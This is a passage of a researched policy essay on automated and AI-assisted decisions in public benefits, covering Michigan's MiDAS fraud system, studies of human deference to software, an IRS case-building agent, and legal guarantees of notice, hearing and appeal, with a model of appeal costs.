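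A reviewer who applies the same rule as the software to the same incomplete file will usually get the same answer. In Michigan, staff who decided unemployment fraud cases used the same if-then rules as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement to averaging wages over the quarter. In another 15%, the agency had since reached the claimant and learned something new. Staff may also have lacked the same facts as the software. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that internal records pointed to a major fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

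It was also hard to establish who had decided a case. In the lawsuit, the agency estimated that automation might have produced only 14.8% of the fraud findings, but its own review implies that automation produced 64% of the findings that nobody appealed. The two counts must rest on different definitions. In one case, an employee typed in the plaintiff's old answers and opened the investigation, and about four hours later the software moved it from pending to closed. One employee testified that she saw no evidence of automation, and another swore that she had decided the case herself.

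This uncertainty later worked against the claimants. The federal district court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process, but it refused to let about 67,000 people sue together, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. In 2023 an appeals court dismissed the claims against the last two agency supervisors in the case, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that this was not enough.

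A separate case in the state courts ended in a $20 million settlement, which received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). It covered about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused (University of Michigan STPP, 2024), partly because the state's supreme court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Outside the lawsuit, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million after its own reviews. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7%.

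### Do people defer to software?

The MiDAS case does not show whether the investigators trusted the software too much or had to follow its rules. Experiments can distinguish these explanations, and their results are more complicated than automation bias alone would suggest.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants made a decision about teachers using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless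 of the prediction's stated source. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already believe.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but one experiment cannot confirm it. The first result is also limited because it rests on a comparison with a human expert, which would show no difference if people deferred too much to experts and algorithms equally.

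Selective adherence is a particular problem for human review. An agency might add a caseworker to protect claimants from a biased model, but she might overrule it mainly for people she was already inclined to believe.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, which used suggestions of the kind a language model produces. The participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed these suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% of them were correct, depending on the participant.

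Chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' overall scores, but wrong suggestions made them less accurate on individual questions. Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group, and even the least accurate chatbots raised scores by 8 points on average. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18 points. On the easiest questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

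Caseworkers also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. The underlying problem was that they could not tell good advice from bad. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was almost zero (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality.

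The caseworkers could not look anything up during the test, whereas in a real office they could check a manual. About 37% also failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because distraction is part of the job. The best model on Vals AI's current ranking for food stamp questions scores 77%, up from under 70% in an earlier comparison. Those questions differ from the ones in the experiment, but a tool with that accuracy would give a caseworker a wrong answer almost one time in four.

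### A safeguard that protects the software

Policies that require human oversight rely on people to find and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 such policies in 2022 and argued that people mostly cannot do this. He concluded that the policies give false reassurance and legitimise tools without fixing them, because an agency can point to the person who checks a tool's output instead of defending its decision to adopt the tool.

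Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. A democratic body would then have to approve the plan. The MiDAS case supports requiring evidence. Before relying on investigators, Michigan could have given them a few hundred cases with known answers and counted how many false accusations they stopped.

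The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, while the technology keeps its reputation. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the pilots and control-room operators in famous accidents. A caseworker who has two minutes to approve a software recommendation is in a similar position if the agency later asks why she signed it.

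The idea fits Michigan poorly. The state moved the unemployment agency's director to another job, and she was one of the two supervisors who were still defendants in 2023. She became director six months after MiDAS started, but unlike Elish's operators, she had the authority to change how it worked. The idea fits better where an agency keeps a person in the process mainly to sign decisions.

### When review works

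Some reviewers do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child-abuse hotline whose software scored the risk in each call. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, which gave them some basis for doubting the score. MiDAS investigators, by contrast, often had an average and no reply from the claimant.

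The same paper cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased people's reliance on software, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced automation bias. A trial in Colorado gives some idea of how much time matters. Magesh and colleagues had eight unemployment adjudicators draft follow-up questions for claimants and employers, using 200 old claims. The adjudicators used a language model in alternate weeks. Six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared the drafts without knowing where they came from.

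The model made no clear difference to quality, and it saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. But in 56% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, and they preferred the originals in 26%. In the trial, the adjudicators had no backlog, and the interface put the relevant facts in one place. They may also have been better than average, or taken more care because researchers were watching. Still, ordinary working conditions seem to have lowered quality more than the lack of AI did.

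The researchers used a small model that could run inside the state's secure system, so a stronger model might have helped more. All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool useful. An agency that had only surveyed its staff would have concluded that the tool improved their work.

Green's argument is therefore strongest against a rule that requires only that a human take part. It is weaker where the reviewer has evidence other than what the software selected, enough time to read it, and the power to reach a different result without risking her position. Agencies can meet these conditions, but doing so is expensive, and much of the money they hope to save comes from letting staff spend less time on each case.

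### An agent that "builds a case"

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, is piloting an agent that would prepare the evidence for the employee who decides. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) quotes Jim Clifford, who runs the agency's return integrity work, on how it would operate. Existing models already flag unusual tax returns. After the taxpayer replies, the agent would "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision. Clifford said people would always make the judgements and the agent would do "rote" clerical work. He gave no date for wider use.

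Sorting a taxpayer's letters may well be routine, but choosing which of her pages belong in the case requires judgment, because that choice can determine the result.

Suppose the IRS holds a woman's refund because an employer in a state where she has never lived reported wages under her Social Security number. She replies that someone has stolen her identity and encloses her lease, payslips from her real job and a photograph of a police report about the theft. An AI agent summarises her reply for an IRS employee. It accurately reports that she denies working for the second employer and encloses a lease and pay records, but it leaves out the police report, perhaps because the photograph was blurred or because it treated the report as a repeat of her letter. The employee finds nothing to support the claim of theft and keeps the hold.

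If the agent had misread a date on the lease, the employee might have noticed a conflict with other records. An omission creates no such conflict. The agent could have written exactly the same summary for a woman who had never been to the police, so the employee cannot tell the two cases apart from the summary, however carefully she reads it and whatever her experience or authority. She would have to open the original pages, and nothing about this case gives her a reason to. The taxpayer would notice the omission immediately if she saw the summary, but she sees only the decision.

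Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a missing letter from an employer. It notes that the news report does not make clear whether IRS employees will receive the original pages, whether the IRS will keep the summaries, or how anyone would detect an omission. If IRS employees see every page and have time to read them, most of this objection no longer applies.

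Britain's immigration department, the Home Office, tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews (Home Office, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). Alsherif and Deen report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the department rolled it out in April 2026, using GPT-4o, now an old model. They warn that a summary can leave out facts that matter to the claim.

According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, technical specialists in the trial checked every summary and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete before any caseworker saw them. This protected the asylum seekers, but the trial therefore could not show whether caseworkers would have caught the mistakes. Among the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them.

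The minister later told parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim and may use the summary only as an aid (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). This is the right rule, because reading the evidence lets them find what the summary omits. The rule also limits how much time the tool can save, so managers can use the speed of decisions to check whether staff follow it. If decisions become much faster, some staff have probably stopped reading the transcripts.

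Some direct evidence suggests that language models have difficulty choosing relevant material. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* found that models working with Canadian child welfare records could trace the themes of a case over time but could not correctly identify which notes bore on the family's goals. The models also did worse as cases became more complicated, and caseworkers would most welcome summaries of the most complicated files. Newer models may do better.

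Spot checks take less time than reading everything. Suppose an agent summarises 50,000 replies and drops a decisive page from 2% of them, or 1,000. If staff compare the summary with the originals in a random 5% of all cases, they should find about 50 of these omissions, which is plenty to show that the agent has a fault. But about 950 people would still receive a decision based on an incomplete file unless the agency also checked the other cases.

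### Supervising the agent as well as the case

A caseworker who sees one summary at a time can't easily notice that an agent keeps leaving out photographs, so somebody has to look across cases. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) identify five tasks for a public body that uses agents: divide responsibility between the departments involved, test the whole system against the way people now do the work, protect it from attack, monitor what the agents do, and have independent auditors check the rest. For the IRS, testing could mean comparing a sample of summaries with the complete files before launch, and monitoring could include a log of which pages the agent opened.

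The researchers interviewed six German officials from six agencies about how oversight works today. Approval usually depends on an event, such as a new project or a new type of data, and oversight largely stops once a system is running. Data protection and security staff work in separate units and can veto a project. Some project teams shrink their plans before showing them to those units. This process can stop a bad system from being launched, but an agent that takes many small actions every day can go wrong long after it is approved.

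Schmitz and colleagues recommend central coordination, but they would have the departments that use the agent do much of the daily supervision. Technical specialists would get their own monitoring tools, and caseworkers would help design controls in the terms they use at work. A person would take over where old computer systems or paper files leave gaps in what the software can record.

This plan gives more work to staff outside digital units, who interviewees said were already overloaded and saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden. The plan keeps some central control because agents may influence the judgement of the workers who oversee them. Nobody has yet tested it, so the interviews are better evidence of the obstacles than of whether the plan would work. The six officials interviewed had also all attended an AI course that the lead researcher coordinated.

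Looking across cases does not always require advanced tools. In Michigan, the post office returned letters that had never reached the claimants, while MiDAS treated unanswered questionnaires as proof of fraud. Anyone who had compared the returned letters with the fraud findings could have seen that some of the accused had never received the questionnaire.

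## What does the law guarantee a person harmed by an automated decision?

The Michigan claimants whose questionnaires came back in the post had both a legal and a practical complaint. Courts in many countries expect an agency to tell people about a decision and its reasons, hear their side, and let someone independent review the result. Newer laws on data and AI add a role for a human. The United States, the EU, Britain and Australia all offer versions of these guarantees, but nearly all of them apply only when there is a decision.

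### When is a score or a letter a decision?

In 2014 the Australian tax office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich, asking for a lump sum of about A$839,000 and stating that the figure included interest. After he paid, the tax office told him he still owed interest, because the official who had typed his details into a letter template had never decided to waive it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process and an outward sign of its result, and that nobody had gone through the mental process. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law could not keep requiring a human mental process for every decision when agencies were automating so many.

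Under the majority's reasoning, an agency could disown a letter that its own system had sent, and the recipient might have no decision to challenge. Australian social security law reduces this risk by treating a computer's decision as the decision of the department's head.

The EU's Court of Justice took a more practical view in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, decided in December 2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to.

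American judges faced a similar argument in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about software that set the care budgets of disabled adults in Idaho. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued that merely calculating a lower budget did not give anyone the right to a hearing. The appeals court still upheld an order stopping the cuts.

SCHUFA and the Idaho case both depend on how the number affects the person, and neither requires a human mind. The Dutch risk model would be a harder case, because a high score only sent a parent's claim to an official, who could still approve it. Under SCHUFA, much would depend on how closely the official's decision followed the score.

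### Notice and reasons

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. The agency must first give the person timely notice with detailed reasons, so that they know what they have to answer.

Idaho's notices show how software can formally comply with this rule without serving its purpose. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the state set each disabled person's Medicaid budget. Each year an assessor visited the person and ticked boxes on a form about needs such as feeding and dressing. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman it started with $24,477, subtracted $3,191 for her age and added $8,882 for where she lived, which made $30,168 before further adjustments. It then automatically put the result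 into a notice.

The notice came with copies of the form and the calculation, but it did not explain why the budget had fallen since the previous year. The court rejected three versions of the notice. The last version let an assessor tick a box to confirm that she had "observed or verified" a change. If she had relied on someone else's comments, the disabled person might never learn what those comments were. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the state had cut benefits by as much as 40% and called its formula a trade secret.

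European law now has a fairly precise standard for explanations. Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The company could not meet this requirement by giving her a complicated formula, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

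By that standard, a useful Idaho notice could say that the budget would have stayed the same if the assessor had recorded that the woman still needed help getting dressed. The words "actually applied" also matter for language models. A letter that gives lack of evidence as the reason for a refusal would fall short if a hidden instruction about earlier missed appointments had led to the decision.

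Australia's new duty to inform people is much weaker. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy law, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make. This should help journalists and charities find the systems, but a claimant will not learn from it why her own payment stopped.

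### A hearing before the money stops

The Supreme Court soon limited *Goldberg*. George Eldridge, whose disabilities included chronic anxiety, lost his Social Security disability benefits in 1972 after a state agency reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court held by six votes to two that the agency could stop his payments first and hold the hearing later. To decide how much procedure the constitution requires, courts now weigh three factors:

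- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the government, and so the public, would lose by providing the safeguard, including money and staff time

The court thought Eldridge's loss was less severe than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and he would get full back pay if he won. It also thought doctors' reports were well suited to written review. The dissent pointed out that his family had meanwhile lost their home.

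*Mathews v. Eldridge* (FindLaw) records a dispute over how to measure the agency's error rate. Of the decisions that were appealed, 58.6% were reversed, but these made up only 3.3% of all decisions. The court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. The equivalent figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, are 65% and 3%.

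In the Idaho case, the same three factors favoured the claimants. The budgets paid for care that kept disabled people in their own homes and out of institutions, so they stood to lose a great deal. The risk of error was also high. The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with to build its tool, and its own officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That rate would concern most managers, even though the people who asked for reconsideration were probably not typical.

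The safeguards placed little burden on the state by comparison. The state had refused to let people use the scored assessment booklet at hearings because the publisher feared copying. Judge Lynn Winmill found that a confidentiality order could solve most of that problem. He also thought that written standards would save money by shortening hearings.

Better software could change the result of the test. If an agency proved that its agent made fewer mistakes than caseworkers, the case for an extra safeguard would be weaker. Citizens' agents might also affect the result, though no court appears to have considered this. *Goldberg* required an oral hearing partly because most welfare recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper and could not afford someone who could. An agency might now say that anyone can get a competent letter from a chatbot, but the court also wanted recipients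 to be able to adapt their argument to whatever the official seemed to find important, which is hard to do in one letter.

European data law requires less at this stage. It generally lets people give their point of view on an automated decision, but this can happen in writing and after the decision has been made, and the agency does not have to keep paying them in the meantime.

### A human being in the decision

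Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The most important exception for benefits lets a country authorise such decisions by law if it also provides safeguards. Germany's administrative procedure act allows a fully automated decision only where another law permits it and the official would have had no discretion.

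Britain inherited the European rule, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed its default. Since the relevant provisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation may generally automate a significant decision as long as it provides safeguards afterwards. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health data. DWP would therefore need a legal basis and a substantial public interest to automate PIP decisions fully, unless claimants gave explicit consent. The legal basis may be easy to establish, because a 1998 statute already lets a computer make social security decisions.

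| Rule | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing | Human review and a chance to comment and contest, or safeguards set by national law |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to comment and contest, and human intervention |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant, harmful decision rests on the output of a high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
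| US federal guidance | AI output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision | Human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |

An agency could try to avoid the first two rules by having a caseworker approve each result. The British Act requires the caseworker's involvement to be meaningful, and ministers can make regulations about what that means. But the evidence on human review suggests that an outsider would struggle to tell a careful approval from a reflexive one.

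The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap because it also covers decisions that a person makes with help from AI. It classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that the person overseeing a system can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override the system's output. Article 26 requires the agency to choose people with the training and authority to oversee the system, and to tell claimants that it is using it. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

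Claimants will have to wait for most of this. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates their publication to 24 July, and Cooley, another law firm, notes that they took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. The rules for systems such as those used in benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated this October. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so a claimant can hardly count on it before then.

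American federal guidance is already in force, but it has large exceptions. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and to offer people human review and appeal. It presumes that AI used to decide on benefits or detect fraud is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would exclude something like Robodebt. It binds only federal agencies, so it would not have covered Michigan or Idaho. Agencies can waive the requirements, small pilots can be exempt, and the memo gives the public no enforceable rights.

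Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that 12% were high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 uses they would normally presume to be high-impact were not, often because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to judge whether AI is the principal basis. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process.

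In August 2026 the federal personnel office explained how it interprets the test in hiring decisions. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports its advice that AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting it. That is sensible if the official actually does the review. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that summaries and recommendations about a candidate could strongly affect the outcome and still escape the safeguards.

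The IRS AI agent that would "build a case" illustrates the difficulty. If an employee reads all the taxpayer's pages, the agent's summary would probably fall outside the test under the personnel office's reasoning. If she reads only the summary, she has not independently reviewed the data, and the safeguards should apply. But the agency itself decides whether they apply, whereas in SCHUFA a court set the test.

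### An appeal that people can use

Idaho let people appeal, first to a manager, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined the phrase, and the state did not tell people why they had lost. They could then go to a hearing, which usually took two to four hours, but the hearing officer could not change the budget and could only send the case back.

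Many of the people affected could not read the notice, and about 39% had no legal guardian. When asked how the state made sure that someone without family or a willing volunteer could appeal, a manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Judge Winmill ordered the state to define its standard, give reasons, test the tool regularly and let people use the assessment booklet. He also ruled that before the state confirmed a cut, it had to get someone competent to commit to helping the person appeal. With this unusually strong guarantee, he treated administrative burden as a legal problem. The requirement also implies a human helper, so a state could not easily meet it by providing a chatbot.

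Putting the ruling into practice has been much slower. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) says the court approved a settlement in January 2017 in which the state promised a new budget tool. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the claimants' lawyers, reports that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, and that the state had still not introduced a fair system. However, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says Medicaid will train and pay people to help with appeals. The original court order also restored budgets to their level before the July 2011 cuts, which protected people during the litigation.

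Elsewhere, people can generally appeal an automated decision as they would one made by a person. A British claimant can go to the First-tier Tribunal whether a caseworker or a computer refused her claim. Australians had a similar right during Robodebt, but it did little for those who never appealed. After the Royal Commission, the Australian government consulted on a general legal framework for automated decisions from November 2024 to January 2025, but it had not introduced a bill by mid-2025.

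### Steps that come before the decision

Suppose an agency's agent flags a woman's claim as risky and asks her for a year of bank statements. She sends them, but the agent's summary leaves out the page that explains a large deposit. A caseworker refuses the claim. She can appeal the refusal, but in most systems she has no separate right to challenge the flag, the request or the summary, although any of them may have decided the outcome. If she gives up because the request is too burdensome, there may be no decision on the merits to appeal.

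The American memo warns that risks can arise even when AI merely informs a decision or "silently declines to take an action", but its safeguards apply only where the output is a principal basis for what the agency does. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts from its high-risk category systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment, provided that they do not materially influence the outcome. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so the flag would probably count as high-risk, but the summary might not.

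By the time she appeals, the records showing what happened may also be gone. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an American agency's use of AI does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a summary counts as one depends partly on whether the agency relied on it. Even if it does count, the agency may be able to destroy it as an "intermediary" record after producing the next document. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that AI used for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. That exception is reasonable for tidying up notes, but if an employee summarises a claimant's file for convenience and then decides the claim from the summary, the exception could remove the best evidence of a mistake.

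The AI Act will require agencies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A slow appeal could easily outlast that.

### When the claimant's agent opened the letter

A citizen's agent might read an agency's email, file it under "benefits" and never tell its user that she has a month to respond. No rule appears to have been written for this case, so she would have to rely on the ordinary rules about notice and late appeals.

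Compliance with those rules usually depends on whether the agency sent the notice properly, and much less often on whether the person read it. American law adds a duty when the agency learns that a notice has not arrived. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the post office had returned a state's letters about unpaid property tax, and the Supreme Court held that the state should have taken further reasonable steps before selling the owner's house. Michigan's returned letters raise the same issue. But when a claimant's agent opens an email, the email does not come back, and the agency may think the claimant has read it.

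The law on representatives offers little help to a claimant whose AI agent misses a deadline. American courts generally hold clients to their lawyers' missed deadlines, though the Supreme Court made an exception in *Maples v. Thomas* (2012) for a prisoner whose lawyers had abandoned him without telling him. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be a representative in this sense. A tribunal would more likely treat it as part of the claimant's own arrangements, like her calendar. Whether the company behind the agent is liable to her is a separate question.

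Her best chance is probably an exception for late requests, such as the one DWP allows for internal reviews. The US Social Security Administration extends deadlines for "good cause", which can include illness, a notice that never arrived, or unusual circumstances in which the claimant could not have known she had to act. An agent's failure to alert her might fit the last of these, but an official could reply that she chose to let software read her post. Both views are reasonable, so the result could depend on the discretion of whoever handles her request.

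## What happens to appeals when filing one costs almost nothing?

An appeal can correct a decision only if someone files it, and most people don't. Claimants of PIP, the British disability benefit, took only about 7% of decisions to a tribunal, and appeals resolved a similar share of Michigan's fraud cases.

People who do challenge a decision often win, as they did in 65% of PIP hearings. In Germany, people lodged about half a million objections (a form of internal review) in 2025 against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support. Sell (2026) reports in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* that between a quarter and a third of completed objections changed the decision at least in part, as did a third of completed lawsuits.

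A chatbot can now draft an objection or an appeal in minutes. If many more people use chatbots for this, tribunals may correct mistakes that nobody used to report, but they may also fill up with weak cases.

### How a cost can sort good appeals from bad ones

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Steven Shavell (1995) asks why a legal system should have appeals when it could spend the same money on better first decisions. He answers that appeals make use of what the losing side knows, since people often have some idea whether a decision against them was wrong. If appealing takes effort, those with a good case are more likely to think it worthwhile, so the tribunal can correct many mistakes while hearing only a fraction of all cases.

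In a simple version of the model, a person appeals when p × B > c. Here p is the chance that the tribunal reverses the decision, B is what the person gains from a reversal, and c is the burden of appealing in money, time and stress.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. Winning an appeal is worth £1,000. The tribunal reverses 70% of the wrong refusals that reach it and 10% of the correct ones. An appeal is therefore worth £700 on average to someone wrongly refused and £100 to someone correctly refused.

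| Cost of an appeal | Who appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Wrong outcomes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £900 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| £300 | The 1,000 with wrong refusals | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| £20 | All 10,000 | 700 | 900 | 1,200 |
| £20, with a more accurate tribunal | The 1,000 with wrong refusals | 900 | 0 | 100 |

When an appeal costs £900, all the agency's mistakes stand. At £300, the cost is useful because it deters only people who would probably lose. At £20, everyone appeals, and the tribunal still corrects 700 mistakes but makes 900 new ones, which leaves more wrong outcomes than if nobody had appealed. Wrongly denying a poor household £1,000 can harm it more than wrongly paying out £1,000 harms the public budget, but an agency could still fairly complain about the result.

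Delay makes the problem worse. If the tribunal can hear 2,000 appeals a year, it finishes the 1,000 appeals in the £300 case within six months but needs five years to hear all 10,000. If the agency refuses another 10,000 claims every year and everyone appeals, the queue grows by 8,000 a year, and people with good cases wait in it with everyone else.

More accurate review could again deter people whose refusals were right from appealing, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the tribunal reversed 90% of wrong refusals and only 1% of right ones. An appeal would then be worth just £10 to someone whose refusal was right, so it wouldn't make sense to pay £20 for it. Any cost between £10 and £900 would separate the two groups, compared with £100 to £700 for the original tribunal. But if an AI agent cut the cost to £5, everyone would appeal again. Accuracy also takes time, which a tribunal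 with a five-year queue doesn't have. If its judges hurried and became worse at telling good cases from bad, weak appeals would become even more attractive.

### Where the model is too neat

The example's least realistic assumption is that an appeal costs everyone the same. An appeal that costs a healthy, confident person £300 in time and worry might cost £900 to someone who is ill or has trouble reading. If half of the people who were wrongly refused were in that position, a nominal cost of £300 would lead to 350 corrections instead of 700. Whether people appealed would then depend on how well they cope with paperwork as well as on the strength of their case.

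Michigan's fraud cases suggest that large numbers of people may fail to appeal decisions that are wrong. Most of the software's fraud findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong, so the lack of an appeal was no sign that a finding was right. An AI agent that made it easier for these people to appeal would help the appeals system correct such errors.

The model also assumes that people judge their chances correctly. Someone with a 10% chance who believes it is 40% will appeal even if it costs £300, and a chatbot that encourages her makes this mistake more likely. Even if a chatbot correctly told her that she had a 10% chance, she would still have good reason to appeal at a cost of £20, because the appeal would be worth £100 to her.

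Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, challenged a different assumption, that judges look only at the original case and infer nothing from the appeal itself. If only people with good cases appeal, a judge who knows this could reverse every appealed decision without reading the case, and then everybody would appeal. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not think the criticism damaged his analysis. The dispute matters less when filing costs almost nothing, because once everyone appeals, an appeal is no evidence of a mistake.

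Appeals can prevent errors as well as correct them. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argues that the threat of an appeal leads to better first decisions, and does so at low cost if decision-makers can predict which decisions would be appealed and avoid making them. In the example, when filing an appeal costs £300, the agency can avoid a hearing by getting the decision right. At £20, every refusal leads to a hearing, whether or not it was correct. The agency would still lose more often when its refusals were wrong, but careful decisions would no longer spare it hearings. It might start granting doubtful claims to save the expense of defending refusals.

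Shavell (2010) proposes letting people choose a cheaper first step, in which the court decides only whether to hear the appeal. Many would choose it to save money, and the court would save money too. People have much less reason to choose it if an AI agent can prepare the full appeal for almost nothing.

### What 84 surges can show

The broadest search for AI-driven demand, Schmitz and colleagues' study of agentic flooding, covered 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax and the courts, in 12 countries. For each country and area, a language model with web search listed services that AI might be affecting, which produced 2,288 candidates. Language models then gathered evidence on most of these and critiqued the results, and a human reviewer made the final selection.

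To qualify, a candidate needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Of all the candidates, 84 qualified, fewer than 4%.

The last condition makes each case more credible, but it also excludes any surge that nobody had already blamed on AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases. Their claims carry some weight because they see the letters, but an agency may also find it more comfortable to blame chatbots than its own decisions or staffing. Only 25 cases include figures on demand over time, and some of those series began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

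Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no causal claim and do not estimate how common flooding is. They point out that, if AI played no part, many separate bodies in different countries must have made the same mistake. This is reasonable, but officials who read the same news stories don't reach their conclusions entirely independently. The collection probably also misses surges that nobody has publicly linked to AI.

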